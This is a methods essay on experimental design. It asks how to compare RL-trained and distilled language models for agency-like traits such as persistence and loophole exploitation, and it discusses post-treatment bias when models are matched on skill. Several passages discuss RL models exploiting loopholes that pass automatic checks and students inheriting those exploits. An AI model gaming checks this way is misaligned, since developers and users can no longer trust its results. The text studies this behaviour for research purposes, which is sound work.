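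Distillation passes on part of this style. Zeng and colleagues scored how closely a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's pattern of moves resembled R1's on MATH-500, with 1 meaning identical. The base model scored 0.77 and the student distilled from R1 scored 0.88. Similarity in how the models divided problems into steps rose only from 0.72 to 0.73. The student seems to have learned R1's habits of when to check and backtrack more than its way of breaking a problem down.

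RL produces different reasoning styles in different models. When Zeng and colleagues trained a small model on an arithmetic puzzle that rewards trying many combinations, it began to explore more widely, while a larger model trained on mathematics problems explored less. Kim and colleagues found that their small RL-trained models used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less often than the base models did. A researcher who measured persistence by counting such words would therefore rate these models as less persistent after RL, although they had become better at solving problems.

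Distilled models may also depend more on those words. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, prevented models from writing "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and other words that often introduce rechecking. Qwen3-32B, which had RL training, was largely unaffected, going from 81.3% to 83.3% on AIME 2024 and from 66.7% to 64.4% on AIME 2025. Three distilled models from the same family lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. On an easier competition, they lost about as little as the RL-trained model.

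Wang, Feng and colleagues suggest that the distilled models had learned a fixed structure of reasoning in which these words were essential. But the distilled models had 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and the RL-trained one had 32 billion, so size could explain the result just as well. A smaller model makes more mistakes and may rely more on the checks that the words introduce. AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems, so 12 points is fewer than four problems. The test would be more informative with a matched pair of the same size. If blocking the words made the distilled model give up after a setback but left the RL-trained model as persistent as before, that would suggest the distilled model had learned the wording of persistence more than the underlying strategy.

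### Using the RL arm's own model as the teacher

An experimenter can remove several of these differences with the distillation control, in which the student trains on text from the RL arm's final model. The student then gets no knowledge from outside the experiment, and it can copy only habits that RL produced or left in place.

| Possible difference between the arms | Outside teacher | RL arm's model as teacher |
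|---|---|---|
| Knowledge the base model lacked | Likely | Largely removed |
| Exploits that only the teacher used | Possible | Removed |
| Style of reasoning | Likely | Reduced |
| Training on the model's own failures | RL arm only | RL arm only |
| Seeing skilled solutions from the first step | Distilled arm only | Distilled arm only |

This choice of teacher may also bring the two arms close in skill, as it did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The experimenter would then have little need to stop either arm early or search for a matching pair. With larger models or longer tasks, the student might not catch up as well.

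The differences in the last two rows of the table remain after matching because they are part of what distinguishes RL from distillation. A student that sees only successful traces gets no correction for its own mistakes, and it may not know how to recover from a mistake that its teacher no longer makes. This could be one reason if such a student were less persistent than its teacher.

Filtering the traces can also create a new difference. Suppose the RL model exploits a loophole in 20 of 100 responses, all of which pass the automatic check, and half of its 80 honest attempts also pass. If the experimenter keeps only the 60 responses that pass, a third of the student's training examples are exploits, compared with a fifth of the teacher's original responses. Filtering also removes the failed attempts, which show most clearly whether the teacher tends to persist or give up. The experimenter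 should use an unfiltered sample to test whether imitation passes on the teacher's behaviour.

This arm tests only whether RL does something to a model that imitating the RL model's text can't reproduce. It doesn't show whether RL makes models more agentic than the usual distillation from a large outside teacher. Such teachers have often been trained with RL themselves, as R1 was, so the usual comparison is partly between a model's own RL and imitation of another model's RL.

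### Skill is itself a result of training

Even if the arms had no differences of this kind, matching finished models on skill could give the wrong answer. A simple model of many training runs from the same base shows why. Let M be 1 for an RL run and 0 for a distilled one, let C be the run's final skill, and let A be its agency score. Let U be an unmeasured trait of the run that affects both skill and agency. For example, some runs might happen to develop a habit of trying a second approach early in training, which would raise both accuracy and persistence. Assume that U has the same average in both arms and that

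$$C = dM + U$$

$$A = bM + aC + cU$$

Here d is the effect of choosing RL on skill, a is the effect of skill on agency, and c is the effect of U on agency apart from skill. Researchers usually hope to isolate b, the effect of RL on agency that doesn't pass through skill.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the difference between the arms without any matching:

$$A = (b + ad)M + (a + c)U$$

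Because U has the same average in both arms, the average difference is b + ad. This is the total effect of choosing RL, including the part that comes from the change in skill.

To find the difference at equal skill, rewrite the first equation as U = C − dM and substitute that instead:

$$A = (b - cd)M + (a + c)C$$

When C is the same for both runs, the difference is b − cd. It equals b only if c or d is zero.

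Suppose a is 0.5, b is 2, c is 0.3 and d is 10, so that RL raises skill by 10 points. The table shows an average run from each arm and a distilled run that matches the RL run's skill.

| | Average RL run | Average distilled run | Matched distilled run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured trait, U | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Skill, C | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Agency score, A | 47 | 40 | 48 |

RL raises agency by 7 points in total, and 2 of those points don't depend on skill. Yet the matched comparison gives −1, as if RL reduced agency. This happens because a distilled run reaches a skill of 60 only if its unmeasured trait, U, is unusually high, and U also raises agency. In this model, a distilled run and an RL run with equal skill always differ in U by exactly d.

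The bias has the opposite sign when distillation produces the more skilled model, as it did in DeepSeek's experiment. If d is −10 and everything else stays the same, the total effect is −3 and the matched difference is 5, while the direct effect is still 2. The RL model would then look less agentic than the distilled model before matching and much more agentic after it.

### The same problem in other fields

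Rosenbaum (1984) analysed this problem in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*. As *Causal Inference* (2017) summarises his result, researchers generally get a biased estimate if they adjust for a variable that the treatment can affect as though it had been fixed beforehand. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a medical example. A good treatment can save weak patients who would otherwise have died, so comparing only survivors would set a treated group with more weak patients against a stronger control group.

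Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) show the effect with real data in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*. They gave 1,234 people a short biography of Allison Eid, a state supreme court judge. A randomly chosen group also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Reading this reduced support for keeping her in her post by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among people who placed themselves close to Eid politically, it appeared to increase support by 0.26 points.

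The increase was misleading because reading about Trump had made Eid seem more conservative. Among people who felt close to her, those who had read about him were therefore more conservative than those who had not. Choosing people who felt equally close undid the random assignment, just as choosing runs with equal skill can leave the arms unequal in U.

Montgomery and colleagues also warn against assuming that adjusting for a variable is safe because the two groups don't differ significantly on it. A training method could raise skill in some runs and lower it in others, leaving the averages equal. Runs with the same skill could still differ in other ways.

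Even a perfectly adjusted comparison would answer a different question from the unadjusted one. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains that adjusting for a variable through which a treatment works leaves only the treatment's direct effect. This is over-adjustment, as defined in *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009), if the aim is to find the total effect. A company deciding how to train its next model probably cares about the total effect, because users will encounter the agency whether or not it came from greater skill. A researcher asking whether outcome rewards shape behaviour independently of skill wants the direct effect.

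The direct effect, b, still combines the effect of reward with other differences between the arms. With an outside teacher, it includes every difference that doesn't work through skill, such as exploits the student copied. A positive b could mean that RL made one arm more agentic, or that a cautious teacher made the other arm less so.

### Choosing when to stop training

One reply is that comparing checkpoints doesn't select lucky runs, because the experimenter controls training length, unlike U. This reply is sound but incomplete. Suppose both arms in the example trained for 400 steps, and another 200 steps of distillation would raise skill by 10 points. The average distilled run would then reach a skill of 60 with U still at 50, and its agency score would be 45. The RL run scores 47, so the difference is 2, which is the direct effect.

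This works only if the experimenter keeps every run. If the experimenter drops distilled runs that never reach a skill of 60, the remaining runs will tend to have a high U, and the original bias returns. A safer procedure is to use a few trial runs to choose a stopping point for each arm, then train new runs to those points and include all of them.

The reply also assumes that training length affects agency only through skill. That is doubtful for RL, because the longer it continues, the more it reinforces whatever earns reward. In the example, the experimenter could instead have matched the arms by stopping RL after 200 steps, at a skill of 50. If the direct effect builds up evenly over the full 400 steps, it would have reached only 1 point by then. The comparison would be free of bias from U, but it would measure the effect of half as much RL.

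Exploitation may also rise suddenly during RL, as it did in some of the *Countdown-Code* models. Stopping RL before such a jump could make the distilled and RL models appear to exploit equally often, even though the finished RL model does so far more. The matched result would be correct for a lightly trained model but misleading about the one a developer would release.

When the distilled model is ahead in skill, the experimenter can stop its training early and leave the RL run at full length. But the distilled model then has less time to learn its teacher's habits. Other ways to equalise skill, such as using fewer training examples or a weaker teacher, also change something besides skill. If the gap in agency is about the same with each method, the choice of stopping point probably doesn't explain it.

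### Estimating how large the bias could be

Adjusting for a result of training can still be useful. Rosenbaum allows it in observational studies when the variable is a plausible substitute for an important earlier one that nobody measured. His example is using test scores from the second year of high school in place of scores from before high school. The same reasoning applies to comparisons of released models built on different bases. If nobody has tested the bases, the finished models' scores may partly reflect how skilled the bases were. It doesn't apply when both models start from the same base, because their starting points are already equal.

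Rosenbaum also allows it when the groups differ substantially on a variable that the treatment should hardly have affected. For example, if neither arm's training involved tools but one arm handled them much better, the experimenter might suspect a difference in the starting models or the test software. In both cases, he recommends checking how the conclusion changes under a range of assumptions about the treatment's effect on the variable.

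*Negative Control Outcome Adjustment in Early-Phase Randomized Trials* (2024) describes a check of this kind for vaccine trials. The check relies on the bias being proportional to the treatment's effect on the adjusted variable. In the example here, the direct effect equals the matched difference plus cd. The experimenter can estimate d from the 10-point average difference in skill, but has to try a range of values for c.

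| Assumed value of c | Direct effect implied by a matched difference of −1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 |

A matched difference of −1 would be weak evidence that RL reduces agency, because a fairly small c is enough to change the sign of the direct effect. If the matched difference were 12, c would have to be below −1.2 to make the direct effect negative.

The total difference can narrow the range. In this model, if a and c are both zero or positive, the direct effect lies between the matched difference, b − cd, and the total difference, b + ad, which are −1 and 7 in the example. But for exploit rates a could easily be negative, because a more skilled model has less need for loopholes. If a were −0.2, the total difference would be 0 and the matched difference would still be −1, so the true direct effect of 2 would fall outside the range. These limits are more reliable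 for a measure of agency that the experimenter has good reason to think rises with skill.

### Reporting several differences together

No single comparison answers every question, so researchers should report the total difference alongside several matched comparisons and state what each is meant to show.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Finished models, without matching | How much does agency differ if a developer chooses RL instead of distillation? |
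| Matched on benchmark accuracy | Does a difference remain between models with similar general skill? |
| Matched on success with the loophole closed | Does a difference remain between models that do these tasks equally well honestly? |
| Checkpoints along both training curves | How does the difference change with skill? |
| RL model and a student trained on its text | Does imitation pass on the behaviour that RL produced? |

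Each row should include the skill of both arms, the amount of training each received and the uncertainty in the difference. To measure the total difference, the researcher should choose the length of both runs in advance, because training either arm longer could change the result.

If the RL model shows more agency in the total comparison, and by a similar amount in all the matched ones, a difference in measured skill is unlikely to be the main reason. Testing the student trained on the RL model's text then helps narrow down the cause, because it shows whether imitation alone can reproduce the behaviour.

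A large total difference that disappears after matching is harder to interpret. RL may have increased agency by increasing skill, in which case the finished model is more agentic. The matching may also have paired ordinary RL runs with exceptional distilled ones, or the researcher may have stopped RL before the behaviour developed. Comparing the full-length RL runs with distilled runs trained for longer would help distinguish these explanations.

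The opposite result, a clear matched difference but no total difference, could arise when RL produces the less skilled model. Its lower skill might hide a greater tendency to persist or exploit, which further RL might bring out. But the matched difference could also come from the bias, which favours RL when c is positive and d is negative. Researchers should therefore check whether the difference persists when they match the arms by adjusting training length rather than by selecting individual runs.

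Disagreement among the matched comparisons can also be informative. Suppose the RL arm exploits more loopholes than a distilled arm with the same mathematics score, but no more than a distilled arm that completes the same tasks equally well when the loopholes are closed. The mathematics score probably missed a difference in skills such as searching files or using tools. The second comparison deserves more weight for exploit rates, but it may deserve less for persistence because of over-adjustment.
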